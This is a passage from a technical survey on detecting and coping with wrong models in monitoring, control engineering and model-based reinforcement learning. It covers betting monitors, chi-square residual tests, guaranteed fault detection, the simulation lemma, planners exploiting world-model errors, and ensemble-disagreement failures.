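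Suppose the robust model for the bridge allows a chance of a fall between 0.0005 and 0.002. If the bettor suspects 0.02, the best fair bet uses the closest value in that range, 0.002. A fall then multiplies the stake by 10 instead of 20, and the estimated time to an alarm rises from 73 crossings to 106. The alarm takes longer because the monitor must not raise alarms about errors within the stated range. Kurečka and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of robust models that includes this one, any monitor with a valid false-alarm guarantee can be matched by a betting monitor that raises the alarm at least as early on every possible run, so a designer needs to consider only betting monitors.

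The remaining problem is to choose good bets without knowing the truth. The main example in their paper is a robot on a line of cells that tries to step left or right. In the model, a step succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves the robot the opposite way. The robust version of the model allows any success probability from 0.65 to 0.85. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so steps to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and steps to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the allowed range.

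If the robot steps left and right equally often, a monitor based on prediction scores cannot detect the wind, however much data it collects. The average success rate is $(0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75$, as the model predicts. The score depends only on the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred, so the extra successes in one direction cancel the missing ones in the other.

The weather-dependent bridge has the same structure. A model that gives a constant 0.02 chance of a fall is right on average, so a monitor that checks only predicted probabilities finds about as many falls as the model predicts. A bettor who can see the weather will bet on falls when it is wet and on safe crossings when it is dry. By the same rule of thumb, that bettor's stake reaches 20 after about 105 crossings in a typical mix of weather.

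When the robot on the line steps left 90% of the time, the errors no longer cancel, so the monitors can be compared by how quickly they raise an alarm. The line has 13 cells and the alarm threshold is 20.

| Monitor | What it bets on | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reference | The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| Coordinate-based | Positions on the line | 350 |
| Score-based | The model's predicted probabilities | 1,200 |
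| Transition-based | Each cell and action separately | 2,100 |

The transition-based monitor can in principle detect any error, but it has to learn about the wind separately in every cell. The score-based monitor has little to learn but also has little information to use. The coordinate-based monitor does better because it pools evidence from all the cells and uses a feature related to the wind.

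To learn which bets work, Kurečka and colleagues run 300 bettors side by side, each with its own randomly drawn betting rule, and track their average stake. An average of fair bets is also fair, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. As bettors with bad rules lose their money, a successful one comes to dominate the average. Not knowing in advance which rule works weakens the test only by a limited amount, because the average must be at least 20 as soon as any one bettor's stake reaches 6,000.

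They tested the design on 925 combinations of environment, error and model type, drawn from 23 environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each combination. When the model was adequate, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the promised 5%. When it was inadequate, they considered about 210,000 runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the truth raised an alarm. Their own monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the transition-based one. The score-based monitor raised the alarm before theirs on 11.6% of the runs, and the transition-based monitor did so on 12.0%.

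That version of the monitor used only the model's own predicted probabilities. On the grid environments, where a wind again caused the error, a version that also used the robot's coordinates detected nearly twice as many errors as the version without them, and 5.6 times as many as the transition-based monitor. However, the researchers had added the wind themselves and knew that direction mattered. An owner who does not suspect the weather has no reason to give the monitor a moisture sensor, and without one, the bettor on the weather-dependent bridge sees only a fall rate of 0.02, which looks correct.

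## Rejecting models in control engineering

Control engineers usually know more about their machines than the robot's owner knows about the bridge. They can write down the physics, bound the noise in each sensor and list the parts that are likely to break. They can therefore build tests that the owner could not, including some that guarantee an alarm within a fixed time.

### Residuals and the chi-square test

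A controller is a program that steers a machine towards a target. To keep the delivery robot in the middle of the bridge, the controller needs a model of the robot's motion to predict how far a turn of the wheels will move it. The residual is the sensor's measurement minus the model's prediction. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) traces model-based fault diagnosis to work by Beard in 1971, which aimed to replace duplicate hardware. The engineer checks a sensor against the model's prediction instead of fitting a second sensor.

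Many controllers get their predictions from a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the machine's state from the previous estimate and the latest command, reads the sensors, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. It also predicts how large the residuals should be. That prediction depends on two noise settings, one for random disturbances to the machine and one for sensor errors.

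Even a correct model leaves residuals, so the engineer has to judge whether they are too large. *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives the usual statistic. If $e$ is the list of residuals at one step and $S$ is the covariance matrix that the filter predicts for them, then

$$\epsilon = e^\top S^{-1} e.$$

If the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, $\epsilon$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement, so its average equals the number of measurements. For two measurements, the average is 2 and 5% of values exceed 5.99.

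Suppose the robot measures its sideways position and its heading, and the filter predicts independent residuals with standard deviations of 2 cm and 1 degree. A reading differs from the prediction by 3 cm and 2.5 degrees. Then

$$\epsilon = (3/2)^2 + (2.5/1)^2 = 8.5,$$

which is above the limit. A correct model would produce a value this large only 1.4% of the time. A single alarm proves little, however. At ten readings a second, a correct model will exceed the limit about once every two seconds, so engineers average the statistic over many readings or use a sequential test such as the betting monitors described earlier.

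### How a noise setting hides a wrong model

If the engineer doubles both predicted standard deviations, the same reading gives $\epsilon = 2.1$ and raises no alarm. Larger noise settings always lower the statistic, and *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that it falls to zero as the predicted covariance grows without limit. The paper therefore uses a two-sided test, in which an average that is too low also counts against the filter. With a correct model and doubled standard deviations, the average would be 0.5 instead of 2, and the two-sided test would soon detect the inflated setting.

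The two-sided test can still pass a filter whose model and noise level are both wrong. Suppose the model omits a steady crosswind, so the sideways residuals average 3.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Their mean square is $3.5^2 + 2^2 \approx 16$. If the filter treats the wind as noise and predicts a standard deviation of 4 cm, whose square is also 16, the sideways measurement contributes about 1 to the average of $\epsilon$, as it should. The statistic exceeds 5.99 only about 3% of the time, less often than with a correct model.

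An engineer can easily choose such a setting by accident. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes filter tuning as choosing parameters to optimise performance, partly so that the filter's stated uncertainty matches its real errors. If the engineer adjusts the noise until $\epsilon$ has the right average, checking that average later on similar data barely tests the rest of the model. The remedy is to check also that the residuals average zero and that one residual does not help to predict the next, since both are true of a correct model. A constant offset of 3.5 cm would be obvious in a plot of a few dozen readings.

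### Observations that no allowed disturbance can explain

Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, asked whether the data are possible under the model instead of how likely they are. Their models include unknown noise and an unknown deviation of the machine from its nominal description, both limited in size. The test searches for a noise signal and a deviation within these limits that together reproduce the measurements exactly. If no such pair exists, the data invalidate the model.

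Suppose the robot's speed $y_t$ depends on the command $u_t$ through a fixed but unknown factor $g$ and some noise $w_t$:

$$y_t = g\,u_t + w_t, \qquad 0.9 \le g \le 1.1, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.05.$$

A command of 1 produces a speed of 1.13, which is possible if $g$ is between 1.08 and 1.10. A command of 2 produces a speed of 1.90, which is possible if $g$ is between 0.925 and 0.975. Each reading is acceptable alone, but no single $g$ fits both, so the model is invalid. The two readings would be consistent only if the noise could reach 0.12, more than twice its limit.

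Smith and Doyle compute this kind of minimum for much more general models, and suggest using it to monitor a machine in service. If the noise or deviation needed to explain the data rises slowly, the machine may be wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean something has broken. Their method needs measurements expressed as frequencies, and they concede that their assumptions severely restrict which experiments an engineer can use. *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) treats the problem for readings taken one after another in time, which is how most machines record them.

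Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading name, because data can only invalidate a model. A model that survives every experiment may fail the next one. Generous limits also make it easy for a model to survive, and the robot's model would have passed with a noise limit of 0.12. If the limits are too tight, one freak sensor reading will rule out a good model. Invalidation avoids the false alarms of a statistical test only to the extent that the limits are accurate.

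### When a fault must become visible

An engineer who knows how a part is likely to fail can write a second model, of the machine with that fault, and work out in advance how long the fault could stay hidden. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the length-$T$ behaviour of a model $G$, written $\mathcal{B}^T(G)$, as the set of all sequences of $T$ inputs and outputs that the model could produce with some permitted starting state, noise and parameters. A fault model $G^f$ is $T$-detectable if

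$$\mathcal{B}^T(G) \cap \mathcal{B}^T(G^f) = \emptyset.$$

In words, the faulty machine cannot produce any sequence of $T$ readings that the healthy machine could also produce. If this holds and the fault persists, a monitor that tests only the latest $T$ readings against the healthy model will raise an alarm within $T$ steps of the fault. It never raises a false alarm if the healthy model is correct.

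Suppose the healthy robot advances exactly 1 m per step and a robot with a slipping wheel advances 0.9 m. The starting position is unknown, and the position sensor is accurate to within 0.1 m. The two models drift apart by 0.1 m per step, and sensor errors can hide up to 0.4 m of drift. Five readings span four steps and may fit both models, but six cannot, so $T = 6$. If the healthy model instead allows any advance between 0.9 m and 1.1 m, the slipping robot also fits it, and no amount of data will reveal the fault.

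The paper's main example is a simulated four-room building heated by water pipes in two concrete slabs. A valve sticks halfway, which changes the temperatures so little that they can stay in their normal range. Harirchi and Ozay proved that the fault must show within eight readings, or 40 minutes. In their simulation, the alarm came at the third reading after the valve stuck.

They also compared sets of sensors, and placement mattered far more than any refinement of the test. With noise and uncertainty included, six or seven readings were enough for every set that measured the temperature of the slab heated through the faulty valve. Sensors in the rooms alone needed more than 100 readings, which took over eight hours. Without noise or uncertainty, the room sensors would have needed only two.

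If the two sets of behaviour overlap for a given $T$, the monitor can miss the fault unless it keeps a longer record, and even that may not help. For the simplest linear models, with no noise, a fault that can go undetected for $2n+1$ steps can go undetected forever, where $n$ is the number of variables in the machine's state. *Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an intermediate example, a system in which every error eventually shows but the delay has no upper limit. A proof that a fault will "eventually" be detected may therefore not be a useful guarantee.

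Some faults can't be detected while the machine is not using the broken part. In a variant of the heating example, the valve closes properly but opens only halfway. While its pump is off, the faulty building behaves like a healthy one. In the simulation, no alarm sounded for the first 30 readings, but one sounded as soon as the pump came on. Harirchi and Ozay therefore guarantee that the fault will show within eight readings only if the pump is on when the monitoring window begins. They suggest that a fault with no effect on behaviour may not matter much in operation. That is reasonable for a heating valve, but less so for an emergency brake, where the fault might not show until the brake fails to prevent an accident. Engineers can test such parts with an input chosen to expose the fault.

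### Telling one fault from another

An alarm from the healthy model's monitor does not identify which fault occurred. To identify it, Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, use one monitor for the healthy machine and one for each known fault. When the data invalidate the healthy model, the fault monitors start and rule out every fault that could not have produced the data.

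The method was tested on a simulated air-conditioning system with readings every ten minutes and three possible faults: a fan at half speed, a cooling pump stuck at half speed, and a humidity sensor that reads too high.

| Fault | Readings that guarantee detection | Readings that guarantee identification |
|---|---|---|
| Slow fan | 4 | 4 |
| Slow pump | 8 | 16 |
| Biased humidity sensor | 16 | 16 |

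The pump fault takes longer to identify than to detect because its effects can resemble those of the biased sensor for up to 16 readings. Harirchi and colleagues also measure how much noise it would take to make two models look the same. In one example this amount stopped growing after about five readings, which suggests that more precise sensors would separate the models but more readings would not. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) gives a related condition for systems in which several parts may fail. No processing of the readings can isolate a fault if its effect on the sensors can match a combination of the other faults' effects.

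A bank of monitors that works by elimination can rule out every candidate and report that none fits when the real fault is not on its list. A Bayesian bank, which gives each candidate a probability, cannot do this. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) warns that it may then assign a high probability to a wrong fault, which is the failure Berk described for learners in general. A repair crew could then be sent to the wrong part.

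### Controllers that are optimal or adaptive

An engineer might try to build a controller that tolerates a wrong model instead of detecting the error. In the 1970s the natural candidate was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which combines a Kalman filter with the feedback rule that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. It is optimal if the model is right. When the controller measures the machine's whole state directly and so needs no filter, the loop also remains stable if the machine responds to commands with anything from half the modelled strength upwards.

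Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margin for error remains once the filter is included. His abstract reads in full: "There are none." He proved it with a machine that has only two state variables. Let $m$ be the true strength of its response to commands divided by the strength in the model, $q$ the weight on errors relative to effort, and $\sigma$ the intensity of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. The loop is unstable whenever

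$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, the system becomes unstable if its response is more than 1% stronger than the model's. With $q = \sigma = 9{,}600$, the margin shrinks to 0.01%. Assuming larger disturbances therefore makes this controller more fragile, because the filter reacts more strongly to sensor readings. Doyle concluded that optimality does not guarantee a stability margin, so engineers must check the margin of each design. He did not claim that every LQG controller is fragile, and he thought that adding carefully chosen fictitious disturbances might improve the margin.

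An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, but this may not be enough to correct a wrong model. By 1980 several research groups had proved that such controllers were stable, provided the designer knew the basic structure of the machine. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when the designer's knowledge of that structure is slightly wrong. The controller was designed for a machine with one slow response, but the simulated machine also had a pair of fast, heavily damped responses of the kind that engineers routinely leave out of their models.

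The system became unstable within 20 seconds when the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which the omitted responses mattered, but not when it oscillated at 8 radians per second. A worse failure occurred with a constant target and a small disturbance at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while one of the controller's parameters drifted, until the system became unstable.

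The failure was caused by the rule for adjusting parameters, which multiplies the current error by a measured signal and adds up the results over time. The disturbance appeared in both the error and the signal, and the product of two matching oscillations does not average to zero, so the parameter kept moving in one direction. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure, which took four times as long when the disturbance was halved. An engineer watching the output would have seen nothing alarming until late, but a plot of the parameter would have shown the drift from the start.

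In a commentary published with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström argued that the drift arises because a constant target gives the controller too little information to fix its parameters. He recommended adding test signals or switching off adaptation when the data are uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer signals could help but did not think they would solve the problem, because the oscillating targets that caused instability were rich by the usual measure. Later designs added safeguards against drift, but the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem, and offers a solution for linear machines whose whole state can be measured.

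### Designing for a set of models

Robust control assumes that the model is wrong and requires the controller to work for every machine in a stated set. The set has to allow for errors in the modeled response, not only for added noise. Smith and Doyle explain that a linear model whose only uncertainty is added noise cannot account for a loss of stability that the nominal model does not predict.

Suppose the robot is off-centre by $e_t$ at step $t$. The controller steers back by $k e_t$, and the wheels deliver $g$ times what it commands, so

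$$e_{t+1} = (1 - kg)\,e_t.$$

If $g$ is exactly 1 in the model, the optimal choice is $k = 1$, which removes the error in a single step. But if $g$ is really 2.5, each step multiplies the error by $-1.5$, and the robot swerves more and more widely until it leaves the bridge. A designer who allows for any $g$ from 0.5 to 2.5 will choose $k = 2/3$, which shrinks the error by at least a third per step across that range. This robust controller is slower when $g$ is 1, taking five steps to reduce the error to below 1% of its original size. At the ends of the range, it takes 12.

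The guarantee holds only for values of $g$ within the assumed range, and the robust controller is also unstable if $g$ is above 3. Extending the range to 3.5 would cover some of these higher values with $k = 1/2$, but the robot would then need seven steps when $g$ is 1 and 17 in the worst case. A wider range also makes a wrong model harder to detect, as it did for the robust model of the bridge. Smith and Doyle wrote in 1992 that no systematic theory existed for choosing these limits. They said that in practice an engineer runs many experiments to try to separate the effects of noise from those of a changed machine.

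## Planning with a wrong model in reinforcement learning

Control engineers can start from known physics, but a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first fits a model of the environment to its experience, then tries out actions in the model instead of the real world. It may compare plans in the model just before acting, or practise there until it has a policy that works without the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls each imagined sequence of events a simulated rollout.

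An agent can practice in a model without real losses, such as the parcels a robot would lose by falling from a bridge. But the model's errors build up over a long rollout, and the planner tends to choose plans that those errors make look better than they are.

### How small errors add up

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If the model gets the robot's heading wrong by one degree, its predicted position is about 2 cm off after 1 m and 17 cm off after 10 m. By then the predicted state may not appear in the training data, which would likely make the next prediction worse.

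Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this effect with a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. He trained one version to predict a single step from real data and another to predict several steps from its own earlier predictions. On held-out recordings, the single-step version's error over forecasts of 368 steps, about seven seconds, was 5.9 times that of the multi-step version. Yet the single-step version was slightly better at predicting one step on short stretches of data, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy over a long rollout.

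### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in estimating a policy's value with a wrong model. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a policy's value can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at a discount of 0.99.

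Let $\epsilon_R$ be the model's largest error about the reward of a step. Let $\epsilon_T$ be its largest error about the next state, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. In the version given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the policy's true value $V$ and its value in the model $\hat V$ satisfy

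$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose the model has the rewards right but makes the probability of one next state 0.01 too high and that of another 0.01 too low, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. At a discount of 0.99, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.02 / (2 \times 0.01^2) = 99$, which guarantees almost nothing because values only run from 0 to 100.

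Lobel and Parr showed that the bound is too pessimistic, because it lets the model misplace another 1% at every step until it has misplaced more probability than there is. They proved that the largest possible error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which comes to 49.7 in this case. An example shows that the figure cannot be improved. A robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays on the bridge. In the model it never falls, so its value is 100. In reality it has a 1% chance per step of falling in and never getting out, and its value is 50.3. Even an error a tenth of that size, one fall in a thousand steps, can change the value by 9.

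The reward lost by choosing a plan with the model can be twice as large, because the model may overestimate the chosen plan and underestimate the best one. Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the model is wrong everywhere and always in the most harmful direction. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with a looser constant. A model can do well by that measure even if it is very wrong about places the robot never goes. But the planner determines where the robot goes, and it may steer the robot toward places where the model is wrong.

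*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that tighter analysis can add little more, so improvements have to come from how engineers train the model.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the planner compares plans that are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is as likely to overestimate a plan's value as to underestimate it. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and because the plans are equally good, that is the plan with the highest error. On average, the model overestimates the value of the chosen plan by about 1.5 when the planner compares 10 plans, 2.5 when it compares 100, and 3.9 when it compares 10,000.

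When all the plans are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen plan does worse than predicted. When some plans are better than others, the planner may also choose a worse one. If one plan among 100 is truly better than the rest by 2, the planner picks it only about 32% of the time. With 10,000 plans, the figure falls to about 4%. A wider search can therefore lead to a worse choice, unless it also adds better plans.

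Plans that share most of their steps also share most of their errors, so the overrating is smaller than the arithmetic for independent errors suggests. Uneven data make it larger. Suppose 50 plans use familiar roads, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 use unexplored ones, where it is 1. If all the plans are equally good, the best-looking one is practically certain to be unexplored. A planner therefore tends to pick plans where its model is weak, even without any information about where that is. A verifier's errors can be selected in the same way if an agent searches for plans that pass.

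### A controller that stopped the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an example of this problem, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber used 10,000 games of random play to train one network to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulation these networks produced.

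In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. Sometimes a fireball began to form, and the controller moved to make it vanish. No such trick exists in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's whole internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the simulation less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted image. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

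| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters failed to shoot no matter what the controller did, so the controller's simulated score was almost perfect. In the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in reality than in training. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting, because the setting with the highest simulated score had the lowest real score.

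Later methods tried to limit how much a planner can gain from the model's errors. MBPO (2019) uses short rollouts that start from states that really occurred. MOPO and MOReL (both 2020) are for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. MOPO subtracts an estimate of the model's uncertainty from the reward, and MOReL ends a rollout with a penalty when it reaches situations the model has not learned.

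*Towards Safe World Models* points out that with short rollouts, the model may miss a hazard that lies further ahead. Khan and Šiljak (2026) observe in *Nothing to Disagree About* that penalty-based methods are only as good as their uncertainty estimate. That estimate often comes from an ensemble.

### When every model in the ensemble agrees

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Their predictions should be similar where there is plenty of data and tend to differ where there is little, so disagreement can serve as a warning that the predictions may be wrong. The agent can check for disagreement while planning, before it acts.

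Suppose five models of the bridge put the chance of a fall at 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.013. The average is 0.005, so the bridge looks worth 0.5 more than the road. But the standard deviation of the five estimates is about 0.0045, which corresponds to 0.45 in value. A planner that subtracts twice this amount rates the bridge about 0.4 below the road and takes the road.

Now suppose all five models were trained on many dry days, when the true chance is 0.001, and none receives information about the weather. All five estimates will be close to 0.001, so the penalty will almost disappear. On a wet day the true chance is 0.096, but the estimates will still agree, and adding more models of the same kind would not help.

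Khan and Šiljak found a similar failure in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three models that shared one image encoder, then changed the environment and compared each run with an identical run without the change. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

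To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the recent images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of how the block was moving. The one-step prediction error changed by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor, so the models were ignoring the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak suggest that training didn't require the models to learn it, because on the training floor the block moved only while the robot pushed it and the friction never varied. On a slippery floor, motion is the evidence that something has changed, so models that ignore it lack the information that would make their predictions disagree. The experiment covered one task, and the three models had much less training than the published model they copied, though that model also ignored the motion.

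Even in familiar conditions, disagreement was useful only over short horizons. Its rank correlation with the real error fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 at 15 steps, where 1 would mean that both put the predictions in the same order. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar loss away from the training data. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when a policy for the task chose the actions, but 0.027 when the actions were random.

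Disagreement among models can also rank errors correctly but badly understate their size. In the robot simulator that Singh tested, the rank correlation between disagreement and error 100 steps ahead was 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than the spread among its five models, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread were a proper standard deviation. One reason is that the published code gives every model the average of all five predictions as its next input, so their predictions cannot drift apart. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share of errors smaller than the spread rose to 33%. The models also share most of their network, which limits what they can disagree about.

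*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why disagreement among models fails to measure what they have not learned. If training forces every model towards the same prediction, they can disagree by less than the real uncertainty. If training leaves the prediction open, their disagreement depends on how widely the engineer spread their random starting values.

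### Stopping when predictions fail

Prediction error, which control engineers also use in residual tests, can be high even when the models agree. In the slippery-floor experiment, it doubled while disagreement fell. But the agent can measure this error only after it acts.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, proposed an emergency stop for a controller when its world model's prediction error exceeds a threshold. Engineers often discard the world model once they have trained a policy with it, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running beside the policy. At every step, the model predicted the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, they calculated the error by averaging the absolute differences between the predictions and the observations. The reasoning is that the model and the policy learned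 from the same experience, so a situation the model predicts badly is probably one the policy cannot handle either.

The method was tested on several robots. When gravity was increased by 50% for a simulated walking figure, it kept falling, and the error rose with each fall. When a real 600 g quadcopter was hit with a broomstick in flight, the error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had regained its balance. The experiments demonstrated only detection, because no emergency stop took place.

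Choosing the threshold is hard, as Domberg and Schildbach's test on a simulated robot arm shows. The arm had to pick up a ball and hold it at a target. In normal operation, the error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was moving the ball, then fell to 0.4 as it held the ball still. When they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow to imitate a defect, the error rose to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to catch this defect would also have stopped the healthy arm as it picked up the ball. The chi-square tests of control engineering avoid this problem by comparing each residual with the size the filter predicts, but this method has no predicted size to compare with. The error in predicted reward also rose sharply after the defect, which might have helped distinguish the defect from normal movement. Some other changes could not be distinguished from noise in the overall error, but were often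 visible in individual measurements.

### An alarm without a tuned threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, replaced the fixed threshold with a comparison inside the model. Their agent used DreamerV2, a world model that combines a memory of past events with the current image to estimate the state of the environment. Call this full estimate $q$. The model can also produce an estimate from memory alone, from the image alone, or from neither. The alarm sounds when

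$$D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{memory}}) > D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{neither}}) - D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{image}}),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The left side measures how much the new image surprises a model that has a memory. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has none. In a familiar environment, memory predicts the state well and the image is easy to interpret, so the left side is small and the right side is large. An unfamiliar change tends to raise the left side and lower the right.

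Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in ordinary versions of a grid world, four Atari games and several simulated robots, then ran each agent for 300 episodes in every altered version. They compared a new method for detecting the changes with two others, an ensemble of five models and a pixel-by-pixel comparison of predicted images, both with thresholds tuned for each environment. In unaltered environments, the new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1%, while the ensemble's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the robots. The table gives the average number of steps between the first visible sign of a change and the alarm, for a selection of the tests.

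| Change | New method | Pixel comparison | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | Under 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo (Atari): floors swapped | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
| Boxing (Atari): one arm | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Cart balancing a pole: less damping | 20.2 | 110.8 | 5.3 |
| Four-legged robot: more damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The ensemble's fast result on the cart is misleading because its false-alarm rate there reached 68%, and a detector that sounds that often will probably sound soon after a change even if it hasn't detected it. All three methods did badly on the four-legged robot with more damping. The new method got 0.51 on a standard measure of how well a score separates altered from normal conditions, where 0.5 is chance. Its near-perfect results were mostly for changes that were obvious in the image or in the rules of the game. Unlike the betting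 monitors described earlier, it does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

An alarm can also mean that the agent has reached a part of its old environment that it never explored. In one grid-world test, the intended change was a goal that no longer worked, but the agent often raised the alarm when it saw the back of an open door, which it had never seen because it had always approached from the other side. The method identified the intended change with an accuracy of 0.49, which rose to 0.91 after the agent was trained from both sides of the door. The distinction may not matter for an emergency stop, since an agent that has never seen the back of a door may not know what to do there, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who has to decide whether the environment has changed.

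In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that a surprising observation came from a faulty sensor. An agent with several sensors ignores the ones that cause the most surprise. An agent with one camera rejects an image when its reconstruction error is 5 standard deviations above normal, and relies on the model's prediction until acceptable images return. In simulated driving, agents with this filter lost less performance to glare, jitter and other interference than the alternatives did. When the video model Cosmos was given corrupted video, the filter raised the average quality of its predictions from 0.755 to 0.810.

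Discarding surprising images is sensible when the sensor is wrong but dangerous when the model is wrong. Suppose a plank is missing from the bridge and the robot's camera shows the gap clearly. If the image is surprising enough, the robot will discard it and continue using a model in which the plank is still there. The filter alone cannot tell whether the camera or the model is wrong. The paper suggests that an agent could respond to rejected images cautiously, for example by pulling over, which would be safer in both cases.

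*Towards Safe World Models*, which reviews 163 works available up to September 2026, finds a similar gap between detecting a mismatch and acting on it. The mismatch may come from a changed environment, an outdated observation, or a command that the machine did not carry out as planned. The studies it examines do not demonstrate the whole sequence in which an alarm triggers a timely switch to a backup controller and the switch prevents physical harm. Few of them measure both how confident a model is about hazardous actions and how risky the plans chosen from its predictions are. A model that is well calibrated on average can still lead to risky plans, because the planner keeps choosing the predictions that look most attractive. A more relevant test would score the model on the plans that its planner selects.

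## Why an agent may never learn that its model is wrong

A method that detects model errors through failed predictions works only if a prediction fails. That may never happen if the agent's own choices keep it away from the part of the world that its model gets wrong.

Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.0005 per crossing, but the robot estimates it at 0.05. Like the pessimistic robot described earlier, it always takes the road, although the bridge is worth 0.95 more. It predicts its trips along the road correctly, and those trips contain no information about the bridge, so it can keep losing 0.95 per trip without observing anything it didn't predict. A robot with the opposite error, which estimates the chance at 0.0005 when it is 0.05, will cross the bridge, fall about once in 20 crossings, and soon have the data to correct its estimate.

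A robot can end up with the pessimistic model through bad luck alone. Suppose it begins by using the bridge, and its estimate is the share of its crossings that ended in a fall. A first fall on the 20th crossing gives an estimate of 0.05. A first fall within the first 99 crossings pushes the estimate above 0.01, and the robot never uses the bridge again. If the true chance of a fall is 0.0005 per crossing, this happens to about 5% of robots.

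*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact condition under which a learner that always takes the action that looks best, and never experiments, can get stuck like this. The family of models must contain a "decoy", a wrong model that correctly predicts the payoff of an inferior action and makes that action look best. In the bridge example, the model with a fall rate of 0.05 is a decoy because it correctly predicts the road's payoff and makes the road look better than the bridge.

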